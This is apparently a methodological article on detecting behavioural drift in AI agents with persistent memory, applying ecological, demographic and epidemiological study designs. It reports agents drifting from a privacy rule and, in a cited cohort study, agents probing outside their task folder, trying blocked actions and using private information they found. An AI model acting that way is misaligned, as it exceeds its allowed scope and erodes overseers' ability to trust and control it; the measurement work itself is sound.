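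The equation distinguishes between the invented series for the company's agent. When the decline starts at the date, β₃ is −1 and the jump is zero. When it starts six weeks earlier, β₁ is −1 and both β₂ and β₃ are zero, so the analysis correctly finds no change on the date. An epidemiologist would treat the drift in β₁ as background, but for a company looking for drift it is the result, provided that the control agent has no growing history of its own. If both agents accumulate memories and drift at the same speed, β₁ is also zero.

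When the decline is over before monitoring begins, only β₀ differs from zero. A gap of −12 between two lakes would mean little because lakes differ anyway, but the same gap between two agents that began as clones must have arisen after the copying. Memory is one possible cause.

Comparing averages can even make a successful intervention look harmful. Wauchope and colleagues imagine an elephant population that declines until a hunting ban and then slowly recovers. The ban worked, but the average count after it is lower than the average before. A company that cleaned up a drifting agent's memory and compared average compliance before and after would be misled in the same way.

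In one real example, a wintering population of common mergansers, a species of duck, gained a protected area in 1997. Compared with a similar unprotected population, it showed no significant average change (P = 0.38) or immediate jump (P = 0.97), but its trend improved significantly (P = 0.01).

Interrupted time series works best when the outcome responds quickly or after a known delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues consider lung cancer a poor outcome for studying a smoking ban because the delay is long and varies from person to person. They suggest an intermediate outcome, such as the number of smokers. Drift in an agent may also appear after a long and variable delay. The company could track an intermediate outcome as well, such as the share of stored notes that advise bending the privacy rule, which may change weeks before compliance does.

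If nobody knows when the change began, statistical methods can search for the most likely breakpoint, though Wauchope and colleagues warn that this remains difficult. The search also produces false alarms, because among fifty possible dates one will often look like a turning point by chance. The earlier check on pairs of agents that both lack memory would show how often this happens.

### Short and sustained disturbances

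Ecologists distinguish a pulse, a short disturbance such as a single chemical spill, from a press, a continuing one such as a permanent discharge. The response need not last as long as the disturbance, and it can also last longer. Fish may recover from a spill within weeks, or the spill may kill the oldest fish and alter the population for years. For an agent, a malicious message that someone deletes the next day is a pulse. If the agent stored its own summary of the message before the deletion, the change may last, and it counts as drift only if it does.

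Telling a temporary effect from a lasting change depends on when the agent is tested. A single test session a month after the deletion can show that a change has lasted, but if the agent is back to normal by then, it cannot show whether the agent ever changed. Testing every day for a week and then every week for three months can show both whether the agent changed and whether the change lasted. To fit a temporary effect in a regression, an analyst replaces X with a variable that is 1 only on the date itself, as *Interruption time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average model* does in a study of Covid-19 and gonorrhoea in China.

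A disturbance may also make an agent more erratic without changing its average. Underwood's asymmetrical design can detect this if the company has several controls. With only one control, the company can compare the variance of the gap before and after the date, but this test needs a long series. With six weekly gaps in each period, the standard deviation has to be about 2.2 times as large after the date for the increase to be significant at the 5% level. With 26 weekly gaps in each, 1.4 times is enough. The analyst should remove any trend first, since a steady decline also increases the variance.

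### What is known about the shape of decline

Choosing a shape in advance requires some knowledge of how agents usually decline, and little exists. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task with different numbers of dependent steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric curve, in which each step succeeds with probability r and a task of H steps succeeds with probability r to the power H. In the other 8, success stayed high up to some task length and then collapsed.

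A geometric curve of this kind is not evidence of drift. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 66% of 8-step tasks and 44% of 16-step tasks without changing. Mittal compares short tasks with long ones and does not follow one agent through many tasks.

Drift would appear as a fall in r during the run. Mittal reports that in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. But when steps depend on each other, a wrong value causes errors in the later steps that use it, so accuracy would fall even if the agent had not drifted. Comparing only steps with no earlier error would distinguish drift from these carried-over errors.

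Mittal uses an average r of 0.61 and projects 42% success at 8 steps, but 0.61 to the power 8 is about 2%. The projections may come from averaging many separate curves, some of them nearly flat, in which case no single r describes them. On the task that most resembles real agent work, following a hidden chain with tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at 8 steps and 13% at 16. A geometric curve through the 8-step figure would predict 76% at 16 steps, so this model's success fell much faster than geometric decay. The models tested also include old and small ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so the steepness of their decline is weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

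In Rath's simulation, agents decline at an increasing rate, which is the pattern a company would most want to know about. His stability index, a weighted average of twelve measures, falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Detectable drift appears after a median of 73 interactions. These numbers, like his success rates, follow from the simulation's assumptions, and the small p-values he reports for the success rates reflect how many workflows he chose to simulate.

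The projections also conflict with each other. The two rates imply a loss of at least 0.54 by interaction 400, yet the component that falls fastest loses only 46% by interaction 500. Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, although the simulated decline has already begun by then. This has little effect when the decline starts slowly, but if real agents drift fastest in their first few tasks, the baseline would already include most of the change.

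### Giving an agent a date

Since the company controls its agents' software, it can create the date that BACI needs. The simplest way is a run-in, in which the agent works for some weeks without being able to write to memory, and the company then turns writing on. Before that date, stored memory can't cause drift, so any trend in the gap must have another cause. The run-in also shows how much the gap normally varies from week to week. Its drawback is that ordinary agents start storing notes on their first day, when they may be easiest to influence, whereas an agent with a run-in has already settled into its instructions and its users.

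Switching memory on in stages provides several starting dates. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend introducing a measure in different places at different times, which they call a multiple baseline design. The company could give memory to one group of clones in week 1, another in week 5 and another in week 9, and leave a last group without it throughout. If compliance starts to fall in each group after its own starting date, memory is a much better explanation than a provider's update, which would reach all groups in the same week.

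The analysis contains a trap when the effect grows over time. Suppose memory costs every clone one point a week from the day it is switched on:

| Group | Average change, weeks 1–4 | Average change, weeks 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory from week 1 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| Memory from week 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| No memory | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who uses the early group as the control for the later one gets (−2.5 + 6.5) − (0 + 2.5), or +1.5 points. Memory seems to improve compliance because the control is drifting faster than the average of the later group. Wauchope and colleagues mention that the regressions ecologists often use for many parallel time series have limitations when interventions are staggered. The safe comparison is with clones that have not yet received memory. Using the group that never receives it as the control gives the correct estimate, −2.5 points.

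A company can also use dates that its software already records, such as when an agent compacts its memory. Many agents do this periodically, replacing long records with short summaries, and their behavior could plausibly change suddenly at that point. In Mittal's simpler tasks, success fell faster with task length when the agent kept only a carried summary and its recent history than when it kept everything. But compaction usually happens when the memory is full, so the busiest agents go through it first, and comparing them with the rest may measure the effect of a heavy workload. Setting each agent's compaction date at random avoids this.

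A staged rollout, in which a company releases a feature to 5% of its agents, then 25%, then all, provides starting dates with little extra work. It works as a test only if the company picks the 5% at random and probes the remaining agents on the same days. No controls are left by the last stage, so the test can detect a slow decline only if it appears before then.

### Taking the impact away

A company can create another date by removing the impact. Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe designs in which researchers introduce a measure and later withdraw it to see whether the effect reverses. *Effectiveness of the mHealth intervention ‘MyDayPlan’ to increase physical activity* used this approach to test a digital programme that encourages people to walk more. Participants took 1,424 more steps a day when the programme began, 1,134 fewer when it stopped and 1,181 more when it returned. Step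 counts did not differ significantly between the two periods without the programme. For coincidence to explain this pattern, step counts would have had to shift in the right direction by chance all three times.

Drift complicates the test because the company is looking for lasting change. If compliance recovers when the company turns memory off, the memory was probably responsible. If it doesn't recover, the change may have spread beyond memory, such as into files the agent wrote or its users' habits, or something other than memory may have caused it. The company can tell these explanations apart only by using controls.

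*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), a paper on agents that edit the text describing their own character, tested a partial removal by examining whether restoring the original text also restores the behaviour. The original text specified careful, cautious answers, and the edited text specified quick, decisive ones. In the conditions with memory, the agent also had repeated interactions that rewarded speed and confidence, which it could store. GPT-4.1-mini then answered five risky workplace questions, and GPT-4.1 scored how decisive the answers were.

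| Condition | Description during the test | Stored memories | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful again | Yes | 5.4 |

Of the 5 points gained, 3.4 remained after the revert. Tallam calls this share, 0.68, the hysteresis ratio, after the physics term for a system's failure to return to its old state when the cause of a change is removed. The result suggests that restoring an agent's instructions does not undo what has accumulated in its memory. Because the test used only five questions and one model family, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

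The design also lacks a condition in which an agent keeps the careful description throughout and meets the same users who rewarded speed. Such an agent might have become just as decisive. If so, the stored preferences alone would explain the score of 5.4, and the edit would have had no lasting effect for the revert to undo.

Tallam repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without a judge. Software used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to measure how far each answer was from the control's answer to the same question.

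| Condition | Distance, GPT-4o-mini | Distance, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 |
| Edit only | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edit and memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Reverted | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The average hysteresis ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But the control's distance is necessarily zero because Tallam compared each control answer with itself, so the pilot did not measure a noise floor. If the floor were 0.10, subtracting it would reduce GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.76 (the ratio of the two averages in the table) to about 0.5.

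A more basic problem is that the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance, and they were identical whether or not the description had been edited. Nothing in the reverted agent's context therefore resulted from the edit. Its distance from the control measures the effect of 50 unrelated items on an answer, plus noise. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lasting effect from a general sensitivity to context, and notes that the edited conditions also produced much shorter answers.

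A larger planned experiment adds a condition that restores the description and clears the memory. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, this agent receives the same input as the control, and with a fixed random seed its distance should again be zero by construction, as Tallam points out. With fresh random draws, the same condition would measure the noise floor, which the pilot did not do. The plan also includes inert filler text of the same length as the memories, which would show how much of the change comes from longer input alone.

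## Age, period and cohort effects, and when they can be separated

A company may not know when its agents began to drift, and may have no agent that worked without memory to compare them with. If it started its agents at different times and tested all of them regularly, it still has many records, similar to those demographers have of people born in different years. Demographers divide change into age, period and cohort effects, but they often cannot separate the three from records alone.

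### Three effects in one birth rate

In Puerto Rico, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at the birth rates of the time fell from 5.2 in 1948–1952 to 0.9 in 2023. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (Jiménez González, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) investigates which kind of effect explains the fall.

An age effect depends on time since birth. For example, women in their late forties have few children in any decade. A period effect acts on people of all ages at the same time, as when a recession lowers births among both 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. For example, women born in the 1960s may want smaller families than their mothers did, and so have fewer children at every age.

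Fosse and Winship (2019) stress in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that age, period and cohort are only proxies for underlying causes, such as declining fertility, a recession or longer schooling. This matters for agents because an experimenter can often change the causes of their behavior directly.

### Why records cannot separate the three slopes

A woman who is 30 in 1990 was born in 1960, so her cohort is always the period minus her age. Suppose that all three effects are straight lines:

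outcome = μ + α × age + π × period + γ × cohort

Now add any number k to the age slope α, subtract k from the period slope π, and add k to the cohort slope γ. The prediction changes by

k × age − k × period + k × cohort = k × (age − period + cohort) = 0

because cohort equals period minus age. Every value of k therefore fits the data equally well. A larger sample does not help, since the problem would remain even if the analyst knew every score without error.

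In this example, a company starts one agent each week and tests all its agents weekly. There is no random variation, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The table shows compliance with the privacy rule in percent.

| Agent started in | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 |
| Week 1 | | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Week 2 | | | 90 | 89 |
| Week 3 | | | | 90 |

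One engineer concludes that agents lose one point a week as their memories fill up. Her colleague thinks that the agents do not change at all. In his view the service they run on worsens by one point a week, while the company keeps improving its starting configuration, so that each later-starting agent begins a point better than the one before. It still scores 90 in its first week, because the service has lost a point in the meantime. Both accounts reproduce the whole table, and so does a third:

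| Account | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Agent from week 1, tested in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents drift | −1 | 0 | 0 | 90 − 2 = 88 |
| The service worsens and newer agents are better | 0 | −1 | +1 | 90 − 3 + 1 = 88 |
| Agents drift faster, the service improves and newer agents are worse | −2 | +1 | −1 | 90 − 4 + 3 − 1 = 88 |

The three accounts make the same forecast as long as the trends continue, so the company can ignore the difference if it only wants to forecast next week's scores. But the right remedy depends on which account is correct. If the engineer is right, clearing an old agent's memory will bring its score back to 90, but if her colleague is right, clearing the memory will achieve nothing, and the company should give its old agents the newest configuration.

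Following the same agents over time doesn't separate age, period and cohort effects, as Fosse and Winship point out for studies of people. A group that started together ages as the calendar advances, so the change in its scores is the age slope plus the period slope. Comparing agents of different ages on a single day holds the period fixed, but the agents come from different cohorts, so the comparison gives the age slope minus the cohort slope. Both calculations give −1 in the example, and both results fit all three accounts.

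### What the records do show

The sums of certain slopes are known. In the example, the age and period slopes add up to −1 and the period and cohort slopes add up to 0, so the cohort slope is one point higher than the age slope. This rules out some explanations, such as agents improving with age while agents that start later are worse.

A comparison at a fixed age gives the sum of the period and cohort slopes. Among Puerto Rican women aged 40 to 44, about 10% had no children in a 1995–96 survey and 27% in a 2024 survey. Ageing cannot explain the difference, but the women in the two surveys differ in both birth year and the times they lived through.

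The data also determine departures from a straight line. Suppose that all agents, whatever their age, lose 5 points in week 12 and one point in every other week. Changing k changes the weekly loss attributed to the calendar by the same amount in every week, so the loss in week 12 is 4 points larger than in other weeks for every value of k. Gascoigne and Smith (2021), in *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models*, express this in terms of calculus. The data determine the second derivative of each effect, which is its curvature, but not the first, which is its slope.

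A sudden change by the provider is therefore much easier to recognise than a slow one, and the same is true of drift. If agents' scores fall 3 points in their first week and stay level afterwards, the records show that the first week lowers scores by 3 points more than a later week does, whatever k is, but not that later weeks have no effect. An analyst who is sure that agents never improve with age can conclude that the first week lowers scores by at least 3 points. A steady decline has no such change in slope, so the records cannot show its cause.

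Even the bends need care. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, show what happens when a cohort effect is curved. Because cohort is period minus age, the square of cohort equals

period² − 2 × age × period + age²

A curved cohort effect contains curved age and period effects and an interaction between age and period, meaning that the effect of the date depends on age. Attributing a curve to age, period or cohort is safe only if their effects are additive.

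### How demographers choose among the explanations

According to Fosse and Winship, the most common method is to leave out age, period or cohort, sometimes without saying so. This assumes that the omitted variable has no linear or nonlinear effect, but only the nonlinear part of that assumption can be tested with data.

Mason and colleagues proposed a more flexible model in 1973, with a separate effect for every age group, period and cohort. To make it solvable, an analyst assumes that two groups, usually neighbours, have the same effect. Mason and Smith later assumed this for children aged 5–9 and 10–14 in a study of tuberculosis.

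The assumption determines the value of k. Rodgers warned in 1982 that such constraints look trivial but are "exquisitely precise". In the agent example, assuming that agents are equally compliant in their first and second weeks gives the colleague's account, while assuming that the service was equally good in weeks 0 and 1 gives the engineer's. Both assumptions fit the table perfectly. If two neighbouring groups really differ by 0.2 points, treating them as equal makes each slope wrong by 0.2 points a week, which adds up to 10 points over 50 weeks.

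The study of Puerto Rico also depends on a constraint of this kind. Jiménez González and colleagues hold the effects of two neighbouring cohorts, born in 1948–1952 and 1953–1957, close to zero, which largely fixes the slope between them. They conclude that cohort effects explain the fall in births better than period effects, whereas earlier studies of South Korea and the United States gave more weight to period effects. Puerto Rico may really be different, but part of the disagreement could come from the constraints.

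The intrinsic estimator, which became popular in the 2000s, takes the solutions that fit equally well and picks the one whose effects have the smallest sum of squares. Its defenders, including Fu, Yang and Land, point out that it always gives a single answer, with little sampling error. Its critics reply that the true effects need not have the smallest sum of squares, and that the answer depends on how the analyst sets up the table.

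In the agent example, the estimates depend on the number of dates in the table. Suppose the company has a full table of five ages and five dates, with scores that follow the same pattern as before. The smallest effects are then a loss of 0.88 points per week of age, a loss of 0.12 per calendar week and a gain of 0.12 per week of later start. With 20 dates, the loss from age becomes 0.99 and the other two slopes almost vanish, even though the agents behave identically. The result changes only because more dates add more period and cohort effects to the sum of squares, so the method pushes those slopes closer to zero. Multilevel models, another popular choice, tend to set the cohort slope close to zero for a similar reason.

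The psychologist K. Warner Schaie took a different approach in 1965. A study of a single group, or of a single date, says nothing about whether its findings hold for other groups and dates, so he proposed repeating such studies in sequences. An analyst of a sequence compares two of the three variables and assumes that the remaining one has no effect. Applied to the agent example, his three designs give these results:

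| Design | What the analyst compares | What she must assume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort-sequential | Several cohorts over the same ages | No period effect | Agents lose 1 point a week |
| Time-sequential | The same ages at several dates | No cohort effect | Agents lose 1 point a week |
| Cross-sequential | The same cohorts at several dates | No age effect | The service loses 1 point a week, and each newer agent is 1 point better |

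Two of the designs agree, but this is no evidence for drift, because they agree whenever agents of the same age score the same at different dates, which the colleague's account also predicts. The sequences still show much more than a single group would, including bends and differences between cohorts that do not follow a straight line.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, recommend estimating ranges unless there are good grounds for a single answer. An analyst assumes a range for one slope and uses the known sums to calculate ranges for the other two. Suppose the company is confident that the service changes by no more than 0.3 points a week in either direction. The age slope is −1 minus the period slope, so the drift is between 0.7 and 1.3 points a week. The cohort slope is between −0.3 and +0.3.

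A weaker assumption gives a wider range. If the company assumes only that newer configurations are no worse than older ones and that agents do not improve with age, the drift could be anywhere from 0 to 1 point a week, so the company cannot rule out that its agents are stable.

Bends can narrow the range of possible slopes when the analyst knows something about the shape of an effect. In data on prostate cancer in the United States, Fosse and Winship assumed only that the risk never falls between the ages of 40 and 85. Because of a bend in the data, the risk would dip at some ages unless the age slope was at least 8.1 on their scale. The age and period slopes added up to 7.3, so the period slope had to be negative. The cohort slope was therefore positive, meaning that men born later had a higher risk of a diagnosis.

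In data on arrests for homicide, the same method gave a less definite result. Assuming that the rate rises until the early twenties and falls afterwards made the period slope negative but left the cohort slope anywhere between −1.5 and +1.4. Concluding that later-born men were less likely to be arrested also required assuming that the period effect did not fall steadily during the crack epidemic, between 1980 and 1994. The ranges printed for this last step do not quite match the sums estimated earlier, although the midpoints do, so the exact widths are doubtful. The example shows that a conclusion can rest on one extra assumption about history, which readers can at least see and dispute.

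Fosse and Winship report a result by Winship and Harding that age, period and cohort effects can also be recovered if the analyst has measured every process through which one of them works. This condition is hard to meet in studies of people. An agent's software can log every note in memory and every configuration change, but a provider's changes to a hosted model may stay hidden.

### Age, period and cohort for agents

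The three terms translate to agents like this:

| Effect | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Years since birth | Days since start, or tasks completed |
| Period | Calendar date | Date, including the current version of a hosted model, the tools and the incoming tasks |
| Cohort | Year of birth | Starting model and configuration |

An agent's age can be measured in days since it started or in tasks completed. Of two agents that started on the same day, one may have completed ten times as many tasks as the other. The number of tasks is probably the better measure if drift comes from stored notes, but days may be better if it comes from a scheduled process, such as a nightly clean-up of the memory.

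The model an agent runs on can produce either a period effect or a cohort effect. If every agent calls whatever version the provider currently serves, an update reaches all agents on the same date and is a period effect. If each agent stays on the version it started with, differences between versions are cohort effects. A company may think its agents have stayed on their original versions when they have not, because the provider can change the model behind a fixed name.

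The hourly monitoring that Chauvin and colleagues reported in December 2025 gives an idea of how often this happens. The probabilities they tracked fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour windows. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level for that access point.

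The 37 suspected changes occurred at 29 of the 189 access points, across seven of the ten providers. Over a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, that is 0.86 changes per access point per year. If changes come at random at that rate, an agent that runs for six months has about a one in three chance of encountering one. The rate ranged from none in 6.9 years of monitoring at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks, although the Fireworks rate is based on only nine changes.

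Some of the changes probably made no difference to users. In one case the fragments had new labels but the same probabilities, which suggests a superficial change in how the software divides up text. The method can also miss changes, such as a setting that shortens answers without altering their first fragment. The researchers had no independent record of changes to check their results against. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

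Using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, protects a company's agent from a provider's changes only if the company runs the model itself. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models.

A follow-up suggests that changes may be even more frequent. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied, so that a tiny change to the model switches which is more likely. They tested 53 access points daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That equals 2.4 changes per access point per year, but the period was short and the researchers had picked cheap access points, so this rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

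### Identical clones started on different dates

An experimenter can remove the cohort effect by saving one starting state and launching identical clones from it at intervals. On any day, the company then has clones of several ages working under the same service. The staggered design described earlier instead switched on memory at different dates.

Suppose a company starts clones in weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12 and tests all of them in week 12. A new clone scored 90% in week 0.

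| True cause of the decline | Started in week 0 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 1 point a week | 78 | 82 | 86 | 90 |
| Service worsening by 1 point a week | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Half a point a week from each | 78 | 80 | 82 | 84 |

The oldest clone scores 78 in every row, so its score alone is not enough to tell the causes apart. Drift is the difference between the newest clone's score and the oldest's, and the change in the service is the difference between the newest clone's score and the original 90.

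This works only if the cohort slope is zero, meaning that a clone's start date has no lasting effect on it. Identical starting states do not guarantee this. The demographer Norman Ryder argued in 1965 that cohorts come to differ because events affect people of different ages differently, and the consequences persist. Luo and Hodges build on this idea by modeling a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period. Clones could diverge in the same way. If the refund tool fails for a day in week 4, a new clone may store a note that the tool is unreliable, while an older clone with many successful refunds in its memory ignores the failure. The new clone might then avoid the tool for months.

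The company can check whether the effects of drift and changes in the service add up by measuring the gap between a four-week-old clone and a new one at several dates. If the effects add up, the gap should stay the same apart from random variation. But the check misses a steady trend in starting conditions, which distorts the gap by the same amount every time. For example, if customers become a little ruder each week and a clone's first customers influence it most, the gap will look constant but the estimate of drift will be wrong.

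The clones must also receive the same service on the same day. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Two clones that called the model in the same minute could have received different service. Running several clones per starting date would average out this difference, provided the bugs affected their requests at random.

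### Different work rates

Age in days always equals the date minus the starting date, but age in tasks also depends on how many tasks an agent completes each day. Suppose a company starts identical clones on the same day and randomly assigns half of them 10 tasks a day and the other half 40. After 20 days, the clones in the first group have completed 200 tasks each and lost 4 points, while those in the second have completed 800 each and lost 10.

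If the loss is a fixed amount per task plus a fixed amount per day, the extra 600 tasks caused a loss of 6 points, or 1 point per 100 tasks. The slow clones therefore lost 2 of their 4 points from doing 200 tasks and the other 2 from the passage of 20 days.

The task, period and cohort slopes can be separated here because the clones work at different speeds. Adding k to the effect of each task changes the prediction by 10k a day for the slow clones and by 40k a day for the fast ones, and no single change to the period and cohort slopes can cancel both.

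The experimenter has to assume that drift depends on the number of tasks completed and not on the pace of work. If an agent also drifts with elapsed days, because its memory software rewrites notes every night, the 2 points attributed to days include that drift as well as any change in the service. Fast clones may also fill their memories sooner and lose detail when the software compresses their notes, in which case 800 tasks would affect a fast clone differently from a slow clone that took 80 days to complete them. Random assignment to a pace matters too, because a company that lets demand set the pace will give its busiest agents the most popular, and perhaps the easiest, kinds of request.

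The company should also record age and date in the same units. Gascoigne and Smith show that an additional problem arises when the age groups are wider than the periods, for example when the company records age in four-week blocks and dates in single weeks. A pattern that repeats every four weeks can then move from the period effect to the cohort effect without changing any prediction, so an analyst may see a four-week cycle in the service that does not exist. Gascoigne and Smith suppress the false cycle by fitting smooth curves with a penalty on their "wiggliness". With agents it is often simpler to keep the original daily records ungrouped.

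### Replaying a recorded environment

The experimenter can also increase a clone's age, measured by experience, while the date barely changes. She records six months of customer messages and tool outputs, and later runs a clone through the whole record in a single day. That same afternoon, she tests it against a clone that has not been through the record. Because both run on the same version of the model, the difference between them is the effect of the history.

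Replay can also split the period effect into its parts. If one fresh clone replays the records from January and another replays those from June, on the same day and with the same model, any difference comes from the two months' tasks and tools or from chance. Repeating each run several times shows how much is due to chance.

The result applies to real work only if the record is a fair substitute for the world that produced it. Recorded customers cannot react to what the clone says, and if the clone looks up an order that the original agent never looked up, the record contains no answer. The experimenter then has to make up an answer or stop the run, and this happens more often the more the clone's behaviour departs from the original's. A compressed run also distorts anything that depends on the clock, such as memory software that gives less weight to old notes, unless the experimenter simulates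 the dates as well.

The replaying clone also writes all of its notes with the current model version. If the provider changed the model in March, the original agent wrote its notes from January and February with one version and the rest with another. The clone's drift is therefore a good estimate of how these tasks would change an agent today, but possibly a poor estimate of how the original agent changed.

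### Retired models and inherited memories

These methods all require starting the old agent again. When a provider retires a model, no new clones of the January configuration can start, and every later cohort has a new model. Cohort and period then change together, as they do for people. A provider may also keep a model's name but change the model it refers to. Together AI's public changelog shows that on 29 January 2026 it redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model, one of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected. An agent whose configuration still used that name would have kept its memory but run on the new model.

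Such an agent reads notes that another model wrote. The new model may take a loosely worded reminder as a strict rule, or ignore a warning that the old model heeded. An invented example shows why this doesn't fit into the age-period-cohort scheme. The company tests the old agent and a fresh one without memory, just before and just after the switch:

| Agent | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
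| No memory | 90% | 92% |
| Six months of notes written with the old model | 84% | 80% |

With the old model, six months of history lowered the agent's score by 6 points. The new model scores 2 points higher without memory, so if the effects were additive, the agent with that history should now score 86%. It scores 80%, which means its history now lowers its score by 12 points, although the agent did no work between the two tests. The extra 6-point loss comes from the combination of these notes with the new model, not from age or period alone, and an additive statistical model has no term for that combination.

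The closest evidence on how large such effects might be comes from a handover experiment by Menon and colleagues, in which some newer models drifted after taking over a run from GPT-4o-mini. The models inherited a recent record of actions within a single task, not months of stored notes, so the experiment shows only that one model's history can cause another to drift.

The company needs all four numbers to calculate the extra cost, and it cannot measure the two in the old-model column after that model is retired. Providers do not always announce a change in advance, but a company that tests a fresh clone alongside its old agent every week will have recent numbers from before the change.

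## Following a cohort of agents through their work

An experimenter can control what agents go through by starting clones on chosen dates or replaying recorded tasks, but she cannot assign a habit, because an agent told to explore is following an instruction. To find out whether agents that explore on their own later cause trouble, she has to let them work, record which ones explore, and see what happens next. Epidemiologists call this a prospective cohort study.

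### The Nurses' Health Study

In 1976, 121,700 registered nurses aged 30 to 55 in 11 American states answered a mailed questionnaire about their health and habits, and researchers have sent them a new one every two years since. *Cigarette Smoking and Risk of Stroke in Middle-Aged Women*, by Colditz, Bonita and colleagues, covers the first eight years and the 118,539 women who did not have heart disease, stroke or cancer in 1976. These women had 274 strokes in 908,447 person-years (one person-year is one woman followed for one year), or about 30 strokes a year per 100,000 women. Such a rate can't be calculated from incident reports, because they don't show how many others were at risk. A news story about an agent that leaked data, for example, leaves out the agents that worked for months without leaking.

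The nurses described their smoking before any of them had a stroke, so a diagnosis could not influence their answers. The researchers also kept the answers up to date. *Smoking Cessation and Decreased Risk of Stroke in Women*, by Kawachi, Colditz and colleagues, counted a woman as a smoker only until she quit.

Even when a study records a habit before an illness is diagnosed, the early stages of the illness may have caused the habit. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation. *Combined impact of lifestyle factors on mortality*, another analysis of the nurses, left out 2,797 women who drank no alcohol but had cut down greatly in the previous decade, since alcoholism or disease might have made them stop. Likewise, if an agent starts to double-check its work after a run of mistakes and keeps making them, double-checking will look harmful.

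### Two cohorts of agents

Jiang and Colditz built two cohorts this way. They ran their agents on nine models from five developers, chosen roughly in proportion to each developer's estimated share of use. Each agent started with no history and had a code interpreter, a command line and a notebook that carried its notes from one task to the next. All agents did the same epidemiological data analyses in the same order, and software logged every command. The researchers measured an agent's age in completed tasks because models work at different speeds.

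The safety cohort had 200 agents with 18 tasks each. The exposure was curiosity, defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task did not require. Every agent knew which files were part of its task, but nobody told it to open or avoid the others. The outcome was probing, defined as listing or opening something outside the task folder, searching the system, inspecting the machine's settings or command history, trying something the environment blocked, or using private information the agent had found. This is unrelated to the probes researchers use to test agents.

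Agents were curious in 834 of the 3,600 tasks (23%) and probed in 641 (18%). If an agent had already been curious in the current task, its odds of probing were 1.96 times those of an agent that had never been curious (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). Agents that had been curious only in earlier tasks formed a separate category, as former smokers do in studies of smoking. The analysis adjusted for the model, the task and the number of commands run so far, since an agent that has run more commands has had more chances both to be curious and to probe.

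Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent 25% of probing events (5% to 38%), if curiosity causes probing. In a textbook approximation, the preventable fraction is the share of probing events that followed curiosity, multiplied by 1 − 1/1.96, or 0.49. An estimate of 25% therefore implies that curiosity came before about half of the probing events.

The reliability cohort had 106 agents running on the same nine models, and each agent did 20 tasks. The exposure was checking, which meant examining the data before choosing an analysis rule, for example to see whether the body-mass figures were in valid units. The outcome was a wrong or missing answer, which occurred in 631 of 2,120 tasks (30%). Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer on the next one, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) for each standard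 deviation of checking frequency. If this relationship is causal, about 7% of the wrong answers (0% to 14%) would have been avoided if every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did.

The cohorts also show how behaviour changed as the agents worked:

| Behaviour | Early tasks | Later tasks | Odds ratio per additional task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 32% | 19% | 0.88 (0.85 to 0.90) |
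| Probing | 17–19% | 17–19% | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.01) |
| Checking | 83% | 68% | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.96) |
| Wrong or missing answer | 31% | 29% | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) |

"Early" means the first six of 18 tasks in the safety cohort and the first ten of 20 in the reliability cohort. Jiang and Colditz conclude that waiting for curiosity to fade would not remove the risk of probing.

The average probing rate of 18% describes few of the agents. Only 72 of the 200 ever probed, and they did so in about nine tasks each. If every agent had probed at random in 18% of its tasks, about 194 would have probed at least once. So probing was a habit of some agents, or of some models.

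### An agent's age and the order of its tasks

Every agent did the same tasks in the same order, so the records cannot show whether curiosity faded because the agents learned that the extra files were useless or because the extra files in later tasks looked less interesting. Age and task are confounded here, much as age, period and cohort are in studies of people.

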